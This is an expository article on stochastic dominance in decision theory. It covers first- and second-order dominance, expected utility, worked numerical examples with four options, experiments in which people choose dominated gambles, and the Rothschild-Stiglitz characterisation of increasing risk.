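# Stochastic dominance for ranking uncertain options, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for it

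## Uncertain options as probability distributions

Stochastic dominance ranks uncertain options by comparing their whole probability distributions, whereas simpler methods compare a single figure such as the average. When one option dominates another, everyone in a broad class of decision makers agrees on which is better, so an analyst can rank the two without knowing how any individual weighs gains against risks. Most work uses two versions: first-order dominance, which covers everyone who prefers more to less, and second-order dominance, which covers those who also dislike risk. Because a ranking must hold for everyone in the class, many pairs of options cannot be ranked.

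In practice, the distributions usually come from a sample of observations or repeated runs of a simulation model, so an apparent ranking may be due to chance. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves, is a standard way to check for this.

### Four options and their curves

An option is something a decision maker can choose, such as a crop to plant, a fund to buy, or a design for a building. The method requires only the option's possible outcomes and the probability of each. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019), a paper in philosophical decision theory, identifies an option with a set of payoffs paired with their probabilities, which add up to 1. The outcomes must be numbers on one scale, with higher numbers better. Costs can be included as negative numbers.

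Here are four small options. The unit could be tonnes of grain per hectare or millions of euros.

| Option | Five equally likely outcomes | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 |
| B | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5 |
| C | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 |
| D | 3, 3, 3, 10, 16 | 7 |

Such a list doesn't show how the outcomes of two options are related. If A and B are two crops, for example, the table doesn't show whether A yields 2 in the same dry year that B yields 1, or in a wet year when B yields 9. Two crops with the same outcomes and probabilities count as the same option, regardless of which weather produces each harvest.

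The cumulative distribution function (CDF) turns the list into a curve. Its value F(x) is the probability that the outcome is x or less. For option A, F(6) = 0.6, because three of the five equally likely outcomes (2, 4 and 6) are 6 or less. The curve starts at 0, never falls, and ends at 1. With a short list of outcomes, it is a staircase that is flat between outcomes and jumps at each one.

| Outcome x | A | B | C | D |
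|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 10 to 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

F(x) is the chance of getting x or worse, so a lower curve is better, though newcomers often read it the other way. D's column jumps to 0.6 at an outcome of 3 and stays there until 10, so D gives a 60% chance of getting 3 and otherwise yields 10 or 16.

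For outcomes that are never negative, the mean equals the area between the curve and a horizontal line at height 1. For D that area is 3 × 1 + 7 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.2 = 7. Second-order dominance also compares areas bounded by such curves.

Reading the curve sideways, from probability to outcome, gives the quantile function Q(p). Roughly, a fraction p of the distribution lies below Q(p). A staircase needs a more careful definition, because F jumps over most values of p. Dentcheva and Yi (2025), in *Relaxation of Stochastic Dominance Constraints via Optimal Mass Transport*, use the standard one, in which Q(p) is the smallest outcome x for which F(x) is at least p. Option A's curve never equals 0.5 but first exceeds it at 6, so its median, Q(0.5), is 6. The median of D is 3, less than half its mean. With five equally likely outcomes, Q steps through them in increasing order, staying at each for a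 range of p that is 0.2 wide.

F and Q contain the same information. Applying the quantile function Q to a random number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 gives a result that follows the option's distribution. Many simulation programs generate their random inputs this way.

### Curves built from data

The full probability distribution of a real option is rarely known. A farmer might have records of twenty past harvests, and an engineer might have a thousand runs of a computer model, each with newly drawn random prices and weather. The empirical CDF estimates the unknown distribution from such data. Its value at x is the share of observed or simulated outcomes that are less than or equal to x. Its graph rises by 1/n at each of the n outcomes, or by k/n where k outcomes have the same value.

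If 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 were five recorded harvests instead of a complete list of outcomes, their empirical CDF would still match column A of the table, but it would be an estimate, and five other years would have given a different curve. If the observations are independent, the share of outcomes at or below any fixed x varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(F(x)(1 − F(x))/n), where F is the true CDF and n is the number of observations. When F(x) is 0.5, this is about 0.22 for five observations and 0.016 for a thousand. More runs of a simulation model bring the empirical CDF closer to the distribution the model implies, but they don't correct wrong assumptions about prices or weather.

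A staircase curve can closely approximate any other cumulative curve on a bounded range. Suppose the outcomes are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the range is divided into n equal pieces, and the curve on each piece is replaced with one of its values there. The area between the original and the staircase is then at most 1/n. The economists Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, proved their main theorem for distributions with finitely many steps and then extended it to the rest by approximation. Examples with five outcomes can therefore show the same behaviour as smooth curves.

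### Expected utility and the dislike of risk

Ranking one distribution above another requires an account of what people want from uncertain outcomes. In economics the usual account is expected utility. Machina (2008), in the reference article *Expected Utility Hypothesis*, calls it the predominant model of choice under uncertainty, both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for it. In this model, each person has a utility function U, which assigns a number to every outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes, and the person picks the option with the highest expected utility.

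If U(x) = √x, the utilities of option A's five outcomes are about 1.41, 2, 2.45, 2.83 and 3.16, and their average is 2.37. This number has no meaning by itself, because multiplying U by a positive constant or adding a constant to it changes the average without changing any choice. The average is easier to interpret when converted to a sure amount. An outcome of 5.62 has a utility of 2.37, so someone with this utility function would find A exactly as good as 5.62 for certain. Economists call 5.62 the certainty equivalent of A.

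Two properties of U matter for dominance. If U is increasing, the person prefers more to less. If U is also concave, as √x is, each extra unit adds less utility than the one before.

A person with a concave utility function dislikes risk. For example, a sure outcome of 6 has the same average payment as a coin toss that pays 4 or 8. With U(x) = √x, moving up from 6 to 8 adds 0.38 to utility, while moving down from 6 to 4 subtracts 0.45, so the coin toss has lower expected utility. Machina shows this by drawing a straight line between two points on the utility curve. The expected utility of any gamble between those two outcomes lies on the line, directly above the gamble's mean. A concave curve runs above the line, so receiving the mean for certain gives more utility than the gamble. This is Jensen's inequality, and it holds for any number of outcomes. Rothschild and Stiglitz define a risk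 averter as a person with a concave utility function. A person with a straight-line U is indifferent to risk and considers only the mean, while a person whose U bends upward likes to gamble.

The case for expected utility rests largely on the theorem that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms chooses as if maximising the expectation of some utility function U. Machina sketches the proof. Completeness means that the person can compare any two distributions, transitivity rules out cycles of preference, and continuity rules out jumps. Independence, the most important of the four, means that if someone prefers one lottery to another, mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportion should not reverse the preference.

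People systematically depart from these axioms, as Machina acknowledges. Tarsney objects on different grounds, to the theory as a standard of rationality. Ranking by expectations can require a person to give up a large, nearly certain good for a tiny chance of an astronomical one. It also assigns infinite value to some games that nobody would pay much to play, such as the St. Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles each time a coin comes up the same way again. Tarsney considers stochastic dominance better justified because it requires so little. If two options differ only in the payoff attached to some fixed chance, it requires choosing the one with the better payoff.

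### Whose utility function?

Expected utility theory ranks options for one person whose utility function U is known, but nobody can observe U directly. HET Website's *Riskiness*, a set of teaching notes on the economics of risk, gives this as the reason for comparing prospects by their observable properties instead.

The choice of U matters even among cautious people. The logarithm of x is increasing and concave, like √x, but bends more sharply, and using it lowers the certainty equivalent of option A from 5.62 to 5.21. Someone with the square-root function would therefore keep A rather than exchange it for a sure 5.5, while someone with the logarithm would make the exchange. Neither would be making a mistake. When a town council chooses on behalf of ten thousand residents, each resident has their own such function, and most could not write theirs down.

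We can get around this obstacle by asking which comparisons come out the same for every U of a certain kind. How old this idea is depends on what one counts. Dentcheva and Yi trace second-order dominance to Max Lorenz's 1905 paper on measuring the concentration of wealth. Levy's survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility* (1992) traces various forms of the idea back to 1932. According to the bibliographical note *Stochastic dominance* (1987), J. Karamata published the basic theorem of second-order dominance in 1932, in a short paper on convex functions.

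Statisticians approached the idea differently. In 1947, Henry Mann and Donald Whitney published a test of whether one random variable is "stochastically larger" than another. Lehmann's *Ordered Families of Distributions* (1955) compared several precise definitions of the idea that larger values of a parameter go with larger outcomes.

In economics, Quirk and Saposnik's *Admissibility and Measurable Utility Functions* (1962) linked first-order dominance to increasing utility functions. In 1969, Hadar and Russell, in *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects*, and Giora Hanoch and Haim Levy, working independently, worked out the conditions for first- and second-order dominance. Rothschild and Stiglitz presented early versions of their paper in 1967 and 1968, and acknowledged when they published it in 1970 that neither their problem nor their approach was entirely new. According to Levy, the method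 has been widely used, in fields from finance to agriculture, only since these years.

The main alternative then was mean-variance analysis, which scores an option only by its average and spread. Rothschild and Stiglitz pointed out that it can mislead, because some risk-averse people will prefer the option with the larger variance when two options have the same mean. The known ways to make variance a reliable guide were to assume a quadratic utility function or to allow only distributions that are shifted and stretched copies of one another. Dominance allows any distribution and restricts the class of decision makers instead, as *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (2013) explains.

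### Total and partial orders

One person's preferences can form a total order, whereas the rankings that many people agree on may form only a partial order. Heights form a total order because, of any two people, either one is taller or they are equally tall. Job offers that differ in pay and holidays form only a partial order if one offer ranks above another exactly when it is at least as good on both and better on one. An offer with more pay but shorter holidays than another is then incomparable with it, meaning that neither ranks above the other and they are not tied.

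One person's expected utility ranks all options, allowing ties, so it satisfies the completeness axiom. Ranking by the mean alone is also complete, with A and C tied at 6. Dominance instead requires agreement across a family of utility functions. In the general form given by Dentcheva and Yi, X dominates Y if the expected utility of X is at least that of Y for every function in the family. This relation is transitive because it is transitive for each function separately. It is incomplete if X has the higher expected utility under one function in the family and Y has the higher under another.

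Rothschild and Stiglitz show that when their order does not rank two distributions with the same mean, some risk-averse person prefers the first and another prefers the second.

The larger the family of utility functions a method uses, the fewer pairs of options it can rank. A method that uses a single function ranks every pair, but anyone with a different U can dispute the result. If the family includes every possible function, even those of people who prefer less, one option dominates another only if their distributions are identical. First-order dominance uses all non-decreasing functions. Second-order dominance uses only the concave ones among them, so it ranks every pair that first-order dominance ranks and some others.

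## First-order dominance: better for everyone who prefers more to less

Option X dominates option Y at first order if F_X(x) ≤ F_Y(x) for every outcome x, where F_X(x) is the probability that X yields x or less. X is then at least as likely as Y to exceed any given level. Under this definition, two options with identical distributions dominate each other, so some writers, including Tarsney, also require the inequality to be strict for at least one x.

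Among the four options, A dominates B, because A's curve is 0.2 below B's at outcomes of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and equals it at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. In every other pair the curves cross, so neither option dominates.

### Four statements of one condition

Lee and Whang (2024), in *PySDTest*, the guide to a software package for dominance tests, define the order in three equivalent ways, by curves, quantiles and utilities. del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2018), in *Some Indices to Measure Departures from Stochastic Order*, add a version about generating the two outcomes together. The statements are:

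- The CDF of X never lies above the CDF of Y.
- Every quantile of X is at least as high as the same quantile of Y, so Q_X(p) ≥ Q_Y(p) for every p between 0 and 1.
- Every non-decreasing utility function gives X at least as high an expected utility as Y.
- Some random procedure produces an outcome of X and an outcome of Y together, each with its correct distribution, and the outcome of X is never the lower of the two.

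To see that they are equivalent, suppose X's curve never lies above Y's. Then it reaches any height p at the same outcome or a higher one, so Q_X(p) is at least as high as Q_Y(p). Suppose we draw a single random number p between 0 and 1 and let Q_X(p) be the outcome of X and Q_Y(p) the outcome of Y. Each outcome has its option's distribution, and X's is never lower than Y's. A non-decreasing utility function therefore gives X at least as much utility as Y in every draw, and so also on average.

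Conversely, if X has at least as high an expected utility as Y for every nondecreasing utility function, then X's curve is nowhere above Y's. For any threshold t, let the utility be 1 for outcomes above t and 0 for all others. The expected utility of X is then the probability that X exceeds t, 1 − F_X(t), and the expected utility of Y is 1 − F_Y(t). Since the first is at least as high as the second, F_X(t) ≤ F_Y(t).

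The result also holds for people who always strictly prefer more. A person with this step function is indifferent to most gains, but giving the function a very slight upward slope makes it strictly increasing and changes the expected utilities by as little as we like.

Every non-decreasing utility function is a mixture of such steps. On whole-number outcomes from 1 to 10, for example, √x starts at 1, rises by 0.41 between 1 and 2, by 0.32 between 2 and 3, and so on. The difference in expected utility between two options is therefore a sum over the steps:

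E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)] = Σ_k [u(k+1) − u(k)] × [F_Y(k) − F_X(k)]

The first bracket depends only on the person and is never negative for someone who prefers more to less. The second depends only on the options and is never negative if X dominates Y. For A and B, the second bracket is 0.2 at k = 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and zero elsewhere. Someone with the utility function √x therefore gains 0.2 × (0.41 + 0.27 + 0.21 + 0.18 + 0.16), or about 0.25, in expected utility by choosing A. Another person who prefers more to less would have different numbers in the round brackets, but none would be negative. If X's curve were above Y's at some k, a person whose utility rose only between k and k + 1 would prefer Y.

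### Comparing samples rank by rank

The quantile version gives a quick check for two samples of equal size. When both are sorted from lowest to highest, one dominates the other if its value is at least as high at every rank. A dominates B because its values of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 are higher than B's 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 at every rank. C is at least as high as B at the first four ranks, but its highest value is 8 and B's is 9, so C does not dominate B.

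If the samples differ in size, one can repeat every observation until the sizes match, without changing either empirical CDF. For example, samples of 3 and 5 both become samples of 15.

del Barrio and colleagues illustrate the check with the heights of 20 men and 20 women. Some of the women are taller than some of the men, but once each group stands in order of height, every man is taller than the woman of the same rank. In a second pair of groups, the women are taller at the third and fourth ranks, which is enough to break dominance. Pairing the people differently can reduce the disagreement to one pair in twenty, but not to none.

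Francis Galton used this procedure in 1876 to answer a question from Charles Darwin about two samples of 15 measurements. The order was reversed at only two ranks, and Galton took this as good evidence of a real difference. Later mathematicians showed that if both samples come from the same distribution, the number of reversed ranks is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 15. Two or fewer reversals therefore occur by chance with probability 3/16, which is not rare.

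### Dominance state by state

A state is one way the world might turn out, such as a dry year. X dominates Y state by state if its outcome is at least as high in every state and higher in at least one. Checking this requires knowing what both options yield in each state, whereas first-order dominance depends only on each option's own distribution of outcomes.

Tarsney uses a coin toss to distinguish first-order dominance from state-by-state dominance. One ticket pays $1 on heads and nothing on tails. Another pays $2 on tails and nothing on heads. The second ticket doesn't dominate state by state, because it pays less if the coin lands heads. It does dominate at first order, because both tickets give a 50% chance of at least $1 and only the second gives any chance of $2.

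If X is at least as high as Y in every state, X also first-order dominates Y, because the states pair the outcomes so that X is never lower. The reverse does not hold. Crop A can first-order dominate crop B and still yield 2 in the dry years when B yields 9, so a farmer who planted A will sometimes wish they had planted B.

This difference is easy to overlook when the outcomes belong to people. In *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement*, Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2018) compare athletes under an old and a new training programme, assuming that a more talented athlete does at least as well as a less talented one under either programme. The quantile function then gives the performance of an athlete at each level of talent, and dominance means that nobody does worse under the new programme. Without that assumption, dominance guarantees only that the results of the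 group have improved, and some athletes may have dropped down the ranking and done worse than before.

An engineer who runs two designs through the same thousand simulated winters can compare them winter by winter. The rank check sorts each design's outcomes separately, so it loses track of which outcomes came from the same winter.

### What the mean and the variance miss

If X dominates Y, its mean is at least as high, because X's expected utility is at least as high under every increasing utility function, including u(x) = x. A's mean is 6 and B's is 5, and the difference equals the area between their curves. Dominance can also rank options that cannot be ranked by their means. For example, raising every prize in the St. Petersburg game by 1 produces a game that dominates the original, although both have an infinite mean.

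But a higher mean is not sufficient for dominance. D has the highest mean of the four options and B the lowest, yet D doesn't dominate B. D has a 40% chance of yielding at least 5, while B has a 60% chance, so someone who cares only about getting the 5 needed to pay a debt should choose B.

Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues give an example in which a new programme raises athletes' average performance but the weakest 25% do worse. Performance follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) under both programmes, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the old one, and mean 0.337 and standard deviation 1.5 under the new one. As del Barrio and colleagues point out, one normal distribution can dominate another only if the two have the same variance.

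Considering the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, as well as the mean can still fail to identify the better option. The mean-variance rule ranks one option above another if its mean is at least as high and its variance is no higher, with at least one of these inequalities strict. For example, one option might pay 3 or 7 with equal chances, and another 1 or 2 with equal chances. The first always pays more, because even its worst outcome is better than the second's best. But its variance is also higher, 4 against 0.25, so the rule ranks neither above the other.

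Some analysts turn the rule into a score by subtracting a penalty for variance from the mean, but this score can rank the worse option higher. With a penalty equal to the variance, the better option scores 5 − 4 = 1 and the worse one 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25. This happens because variance counts a distance above the mean as heavily as a distance below it, so increasing a prize can lower the score.

### Changing the scale, and counting costs

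First-order dominance depends only on the order of the outcomes. If h is a strictly increasing function, h(X) exceeds h(t) exactly when X exceeds t, so applying h to the outcomes of both options leaves the comparison unchanged. Analysts get the same result whether they measure harvests in tonnes, the logarithm of tonnes or profit, provided that profit is the same strictly increasing function of tonnage for both options.

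Rankings by the mean lack this property. A and C both have a mean of 6, but A has the higher mean after squaring all the outcomes (44 against 38), and C has the higher mean after taking square roots (2.43 against 2.37). No such change can reverse the ranking of A above B.

When the numbers are costs, the preferred option is the dominated one. If A and B listed the possible repair bills for two boilers, A would still dominate B, but its lower curve would now mean a greater chance of a large bill, so everyone who prefers paying less would choose B. Writing the bills as negative numbers gives the same answer, because B then dominates A. The result of a dominance test therefore can't be interpreted without knowing whether high numbers are good or bad.

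### A minimal demand of rationality

Tarsney knew of no widely discussed normative theory, in philosophy or economics, that permits choosing a dominated option. One argument against such choices starts from a principle that is even harder to reject, that X is better than Y if it is at least as good in every state and better in some. If X first-order dominates Y, we can divide the possibilities into equally likely states and reassign X's outcomes among them so that X meets this condition. With the coin tickets, this means paying the $2 on heads instead of tails. If an option's merit depends only on its outcomes and their probabilities, the reassignment doesn't change X's merit, so the original X was also better than Y.

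Tarsney argues less formally that nobody could reason their way to choosing Y, the dominated option, over X. For any outcome, X is at least as likely as Y to turn out that good or better, and Y is at least as likely as X to turn out that bad or worse.

People who want to avoid regret may reject the assumption that only outcomes and probabilities matter. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, use this pair of lotteries, with prizes in euros:

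| Probability of the state | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant lottery | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Dominated lottery | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Both lotteries pay 30 with probability 20%, but the dominant one pays 9 with probability 42% and the other with only 38%. If the last state occurs, though, someone who picked the dominant lottery gets nothing and knows that the other would have paid 30. In a 1992 experiment by Graham Loomes and colleagues, with payoffs of £10 and £3 instead of 30 and 9, 42% of the 90 participants chose the dominated lottery.

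Tarsney responds to such cases by counting anything a person cares about as part of the outcome's value. If winning nothing feels worse in the last state than in the first, the two zero payoffs are different outcomes, and the dominance may disappear. This defends the principle as a standard of rationality but makes violations harder to prove, because an observer sees only the money.

The principle is so weak that it does not require anyone to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving 10, because the second option is more likely to save at least 10.

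This modesty helps explain why theories that reject much of expected utility keep dominance. Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982, allows a person to give extra weight to the worst or best outcomes. It does so by applying an increasing function W to the probability of doing better than each level. The value of an option is then the utility of the lowest possible outcome plus a sum over the same steps as before:

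Σ_k [u(k+1) − u(k)] × W(1 − F_X(k))

If X dominates Y, then 1 − F_X(k) is at least as large as 1 − F_Y(k) for every k, and W preserves this order. Risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak defended in 2013, has the same form and respects dominance for the same reason.

Prospect theory, a psychological model of choice from 1979, originally weighted the probability of each outcome separately. It overweighted small probabilities, so a 1% chance and a 6% chance together could weigh more than a 7% chance. Splitting a prize into two slightly different ones could then make a lottery more attractive even if one of them was worse than the original prize. According to Tarsney, a cumulative version with rank-dependent weights replaced the 1979 theory in 1992, largely because of such violations of first-order dominance.

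### People who choose the dominated option

Whether people obey dominance depends heavily on how they see the choice. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two boxes of coloured marbles, where the colour of a randomly drawn marble decided the payment. Both boxes held the same percentage of each colour, and one paid at least as much as the other on every colour. All 88 participants chose that box.

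The researchers then merged colours that carried the same payment and put the choice to 124 other people. The boxes now looked like this:

| | White | Red | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better box | 90%, nothing | 7%, win $45 | 1%, lose $10 | 2%, lose $15 |
| Worse box | 90%, nothing | 6%, win $45 | 1%, win $30 | 3%, lose $15 |

This time 58% of participants chose the worse box, although they knew that one in ten of them would play for real money. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the change to how the table matches the colours, since a green marble wins in the worse box and loses in the better one.

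With 124 people, 58% is not significantly different from guessing. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, obtained a clearer result with a method for constructing such choices. They started from a gamble with a 10% chance of $12 and a 90% chance of $96. To make a better gamble, they split the 10% chance in half and raised the prize for one half, which gives 5% for $12, 5% for $14 and 90% for $96. To make a worse one, they split a 5% chance off the 90% and lowered its prize, which gives 10% for $12, 5% for $90 and 85% for $96.

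Of 100 students, 73 chose the worse gamble. Across four such pairs, the students violated dominance 70% of the time, and 41 of them did so in all four. They also offered $7.98 more, on average, for the dominated gambles. In simple checks, where one gamble had a visibly higher prize or a higher chance of a better prize, the violation rate was about 4%. The loss in expected value was never more than 40 cents, but indifference to such small stakes would lead to guessing rather than a consistent preference for the worse gamble.

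Rank-dependent theories can't explain this pattern with any choice of u and W. Birnbaum and Navarrete attribute it to people weighing each line of the description instead of each distinct outcome. The worse gamble has two attractive lines, $90 and $96, and one poor one, while the better gamble has one attractive line and two poor ones.

Birnbaum (2004), in *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory*, tested this explanation against others in four studies with 3,440 participants. It made little difference whether participants saw the probabilities as text, pie charts, numbers of tickets or lists of equally likely prizes. Matching the colours of marbles across the two gambles, which Tversky and Kahneman had blamed, hardly changed the violation rate either.

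Splitting the lines had a much larger effect. When both gambles had four lines with matching probabilities, so that participants could compare them line by line, violations fell from 64.3% to 12.2%. Showing participants the chance of winning each amount or more, which is the comparison that defines dominance, increased violations. In two choices, 80% and 86% of those who saw this format picked the dominated gamble, compared with 59% and 65% of those who read ordinary text.

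Teaching people to do the splitting themselves has had a modest effect. Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025), in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, had participants switch an animation back and forth between the merged and split forms of a choice. Before the training, 68% violated dominance in the merged form, compared with 18% of a separate group who saw the split form. The training reduced violations by 11 percentage points. About 24% of the trained participants changed from the worse gamble to the better one, but 13% changed the other way.

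Violations also occur outside pairs of gambles designed to provoke them. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) gave each participant a series of budgets to divide among three securities, each paying out in a different one of three equally likely states. Buying more of a more expensive security than of a cheaper one violates dominance, because swapping the two amounts gives the same distribution of payments for less money.

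The researchers calculated how much they would have to shrink each person's budgets for the choices to fit a given theory. With less than 5% shrinkage, the choices of 63.1% of participants fitted some consistent set of preferences, 28.0% fitted one that respected dominance, and 16.1% fitted expected utility. Theories that drop the independence axiom but keep dominance therefore leave most departures from expected utility unexplained.

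Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked participants which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then let them reconsider any choices that conflicted with those axioms. Many wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit. Herweg and colleagues changed this design to make motives such as regret easier to see. They found that significantly more people violated transitivity and two other axioms on purpose than by mistake, but this was not true of first-order dominance.

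## Second-order dominance: better for everyone who also dislikes risk

First-order dominance requires everyone who prefers more to less to agree, including people who enjoy gambling, so it ranks only one of the six pairs among A, B, C and D. C pays between 4 and 8 and A pays between 2 and 10, and both have a mean of 6. A gambler may prefer A for its chance of 10, so neither option dominates the other at first order. Second-order dominance requires agreement only among people who prefer more to less and also dislike risk, and it ranks C above A.

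For an option X, let I_X(x) be the area under its CDF to the left of x. X dominates Y at second order if I_X(x) ≤ I_Y(x) for every x. If X's CDF is never above Y's, its area is never larger, so first-order dominance implies second-order dominance. The reverse fails because area accumulates from the left, so X's CDF can rise above Y's at high outcomes if X's area over low outcomes is sufficiently smaller than Y's.

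### The area as an expected shortfall

Suppose a farmer needs a harvest of 7 and plants A. The harvest falls short by 5 if A yields 2, by 3 if it yields 4, by 1 if it yields 6, and otherwise not at all. Each of these three yields has probability 0.2, so the expected shortfall is 0.2 × (5 + 3 + 1) = 1.8. In general, the expected shortfall below a target x is E[max(x − X, 0)], which equals the area I_X(x).

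The two are equal because each outcome below 7 adds a strip of area. A's outcome of 2 raises the CDF by 0.2 from 2 onwards, so up to 7 it adds a strip 5 wide and 0.2 high, whose area is the shortfall times its probability. Outcomes above 7 add nothing. *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 2001) proves the same equality for any distribution with a finite mean by exchanging the order of two integrals.

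X therefore dominates Y at second order exactly when X has the smaller expected shortfall, or an equal one, at every target. The four options have these expected shortfalls:

| Target x | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 16 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

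C's shortfall is never larger than A's. C and D are unranked, because C has the smaller shortfall for targets below 11 and D for targets above 11.

With a finite list of outcomes, I_X consists of straight pieces that change slope only at an outcome. It is therefore enough to compare the areas at the outcomes that occur in either option, rather than at every possible target, as Abe (2024) notes in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*. Above the highest outcome, the expected shortfall is x minus the mean, so an option with a lower mean cannot dominate one with a higher mean.

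### Agreement among risk-averse people

X dominates Y at second order exactly when every non-decreasing concave utility function gives X at least as high an expected utility as Y. One direction has a short proof. The negative of the shortfall, −max(t − x, 0), rises with x up to t and is flat afterwards, so it is a non-decreasing concave utility function. If every such function gives X at least as high an expected utility, then X's expected shortfall is no larger than Y's at every t. Rothschild and Stiglitz use this utility function in their proof.

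For the other direction, take whole-number outcomes from 1 to n and let s_k = u(k+1) − u(k) be the utility of the step from k to k + 1. Rearranging the sum that proved the first-order result gives:

E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)] = s_{n−1} × (mean of X − mean of Y) + Σ_k (s_{k−1} − s_k) × [I_Y(k) − I_X(k)]

The sum runs from k = 2 to n − 1. The last step s_{n−1} is not negative for someone who prefers more to less, and the differences s_{k−1} − s_k are not negative for someone whose steps shrink. If X dominates Y, the remaining factors are not negative either.

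C and A have equal means, so the difference in their expected utilities equals the sum alone. C's shortfall is smaller than A's by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 at the targets from 3 to 9. With u(x) = √x, the sum is 0.06, which matches C's expected utility of 2.43 minus A's 2.37.

### The running-sum check

For two samples of equal size, the check is to sort each from lowest to highest and compute its running totals. X dominates Y if X's total is never lower than Y's at the same position.

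| Option | Lowest | Lowest 2 | Lowest 3 | Lowest 4 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 15 | 22 | 30 |
| D | 3 | 6 | 9 | 19 | 35 |

C is ahead of A until the last column, where they tie, so C dominates A. C also dominates B. D is behind C in every column except the last, where it is ahead, so neither dominates the other. A and D can't be ranked either.

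D dominates B at second order but not at first order. The person who needed 5 to pay a debt had a good reason to choose B over D, but that person's utility jumps at 5 and is flat elsewhere. That function is not concave, so it doesn't affect the second-order ranking.

The running sum works because the total of the k lowest outcomes equals the largest value, over all targets t, of k × t minus the sample's total shortfall below t. For the two lowest outcomes of A, this maximum is reached at t = 4, where the total shortfall is 2 and 2 × 4 − 2 = 6. If one sample's total shortfall is no larger than another's at every target, its running sum is therefore at least as large at every rank. A similar formula gives the shortfalls from the running sums, so the converse also holds. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove the general version in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*, where the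 area under the quantile function from 0 to p replaces the running sum.

Dividing each total by the number of outcomes in it gives the average of the worst fifth, the worst two fifths, and so on. X dominates Y when X's average over every such worst share is at least as high as Y's. A single quantile is less reliable. For example, C dominates A, but C's quantile at 0.7 is 7 and A's is 8. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński point out that value at risk, which banks base on one quantile, can therefore conflict with second-order dominance.

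### The dominated option as the better one plus noise

Rothschild and Stiglitz considered four plausible meanings of "Y is riskier than X" when X and Y have the same mean: Y is X plus noise, every risk-averse person prefers X, Y has more weight in its tails, or Y has the larger variance. They proved that the first three are equivalent to second-order dominance of X over Y with equal means, and that variance gives a different definition.

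C and A illustrate the noise version. Suppose someone holds C but must exchange an outcome of 5 for a lottery that pays 2 with probability 5/8 and 10 with probability 3/8, and an outcome of 7 for a lottery that pays 2 with probability 3/8 and 10 with probability 5/8. They keep outcomes of 4, 6 and 8. The lotteries have means of 5 and 7, so each exchange is fair on average. The person now gets 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 with equal chances, which is option A.

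A has the same distribution as C + Z, where the noise Z has a mean of zero whatever the value of C. By Jensen's inequality, a risk-averse person dislikes swapping a sure amount for a gamble with the same mean, and so prefers C to A.

If the means differ, the noise may also lower the average. X dominates Y at second order exactly when Y has the same distribution as X + Z, where the mean of Z is zero or less given any outcome of X. Every outcome of B is 1 lower than the matching outcome of A, so a person can turn C into B by making the same exchanges and then giving up 1.

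Adding noise that averages zero overall and is uncorrelated with X doesn't guarantee that X dominates the result. Suppose X is equally likely to be 4, 6 or 8, and the noise is 0.5, −1 and 0.5 respectively. The noise averages zero and is uncorrelated with X, but the new outcomes are 4.5, 5 and 8.5. The worst outcome has improved, so X doesn't dominate the new option.

The theorem also concerns distributions only. Crop A's harvest need not be crop C's harvest plus some disturbance in the same field.

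The harder half of the proof assumes dominance and constructs the noise. Rothschild and Stiglitz did this with a sequence of mean-preserving spreads, each of which changes the probabilities of four outcomes, moving some probability from the middle of a distribution towards both ends without changing the mean. According to Abe, two groups of researchers found an error in this step in the 1990s and thought they could repair it, but Deb and Seo gave a counterexample in 2011. Spreads that change the probabilities of three outcomes at a time do work, so the main theorem still holds.

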